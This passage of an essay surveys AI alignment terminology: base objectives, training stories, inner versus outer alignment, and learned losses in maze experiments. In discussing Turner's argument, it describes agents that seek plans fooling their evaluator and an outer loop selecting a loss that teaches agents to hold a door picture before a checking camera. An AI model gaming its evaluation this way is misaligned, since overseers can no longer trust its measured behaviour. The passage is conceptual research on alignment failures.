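A November 2021 thread on the Alignment Forum discussed what the base objective of the language model GPT-3 was. It might be to predict the next word in any text, in typical internet text of 2019, or in text drawn from GPT-3's own training data. The last answer fits the training process best, but it provides no way to score the model on other text. Under that answer, the model could never be pseudo-aligned, because pseudo-alignment requires a base objective that applies outside the training data.

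Hubinger replied that this was the wrong question, and that people should ask for GPT-3's training story instead. A training story consists of a training goal, which describes how the developers hope the trained model will work inside, and a training rationale, which explains why training should produce that model and not another. Hubinger still considers the 2019 terms good for their original case, in which developers want a model that optimizes a specified objective. But people mostly hope that language models will learn something better than optimizing predictive accuracy, so it is true but unhelpful to say that such a model might not optimize its training objective.

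A learned loss needs two training stories. The goal for the outer loop might be a loss that favors doors of any color, and the rationale would be that policies trained on it reach doors in the meta-training mazes. Writing this down makes the flaw fairly easy to see, because the same rationale works equally well for a loss that favors red things. The goal for the inner loop is a policy that seeks doors, and its rationale depends on the outer loop having produced the intended loss. With both stories, we can describe the fault without deciding which optimizer is the base optimizer.

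The person who started the thread worried that training stories would make it easier for developers to convince themselves of "happy fairy tales". A developer using the older terms has to admit that the base objective differs from what people value, but one telling a training story can just say that the model will do what everyone meant. Another participant answered that people already deceive themselves in this way, and that calling the account a story makes the risk more obvious.

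The questioner also tried to defend the older terms by arguing that, although the base objective is ambiguous, a model could be misaligned with every reasonable version of it. This is true of the original maze agent, whose preference for corridor ends matches neither $J$ nor the learned loss, but not of the lamp-seeking policy, because it exactly matches the learned loss, which is one reasonable version of its base objective.

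### Turner's objection to the split

In an interview that Turner quotes, Paul Christiano said that one generally can't look at a system and label one part outer alignment and another inner alignment. He uses the terms mostly for a two-step plan in which developers first find an objective that captures what people want, then build a system that adopts it. Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* argues that this plan is a mistake.

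Turner compares a loss function to a chisel. A loss doesn't have to express the goal that training should produce, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. He also thinks it unwise to build an agent that cares about a score. An agent that wants high evaluations of its plans for making diamonds has a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator, whereas an agent that wants diamonds does not. He adds that human values are inner alignment failures with respect to the brain's reward circuitry. On this view, the couple who decline a rewarding life change for the sake of their plans illustrate how people normally come to have values.

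Learned losses are good evidence for the comparison with a chisel, since neither Singh and colleagues' thirst penalty nor the one-parameter loss expressed the goal it served. Turner's approach also lets us say simply that training on the faulty loss strengthened the habit of walking to lamps, without deciding whether that was an outer or an inner failure.

However, Turner's approach works less well for the outer loop. He wants developers to choose a loss by thinking about what it will teach the model, but an outer loop selects a loss by its score on $J$. A powerful outer loop may find losses that exploit errors in that score. For example, if a camera were used to check whether an agent had reached a door, the outer loop could select a loss that trained agents to hold a picture of a door in front of the camera. Turner's concern about agents that fool their evaluators would then apply to the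 search for the loss, even if no agent wanted a high evaluation.

### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both terms, but with different meanings. In Hubinger's looser 2025 usage, outer alignment concerns oversight and inner alignment concerns generalization, so a faulty learned loss could be either kind of failure. The loss generalized badly, but it is also part of the oversight, since training uses it to evaluate the policy's behavior.

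Byrnes's *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* defines outer and inner alignment for agents that learn a value function, which estimates how much reward a plan will bring. Outer alignment means that the reward function agrees with what the designers want, and inner alignment means that the value function agrees with the reward. He notes that other researchers call the two failures "specification gaming" and "goal misgeneralization". A faulty learned reward is an outer failure under these definitions, though "specification gaming" is an awkward name for it because nobody specified the weight of 0.8 on red.

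In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes relates the pair to how far training shapes an agent's desires to fit its reward. The desires may fit the reward badly if training shapes them too little, and they fit its errors as well if training shapes them too much. This describes the one-parameter loss better than "outer" or "inner" does, since too little training leaves the policy short of 1 and too much carries it past. A reader of the post cautioned that the names suggest a safe middle, even though an agent can have both problems at once. The lamp-favoring loss has no safe middle either, since more training in that building only makes the policy better at finding lamps.

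Some recent experimental papers use narrower terms for what they measure. Brown and Young's 2026 maze study is about "goal generalisation", and Højmark and colleagues measured "reward-seeking" in the same year. Both terms can be used without deciding which loop is the base optimizer. Ouyang and colleagues came closest to naming the middle gap. They called earlier inner losses misaligned with the model's prediction objective, which identified the two objectives they were comparing.
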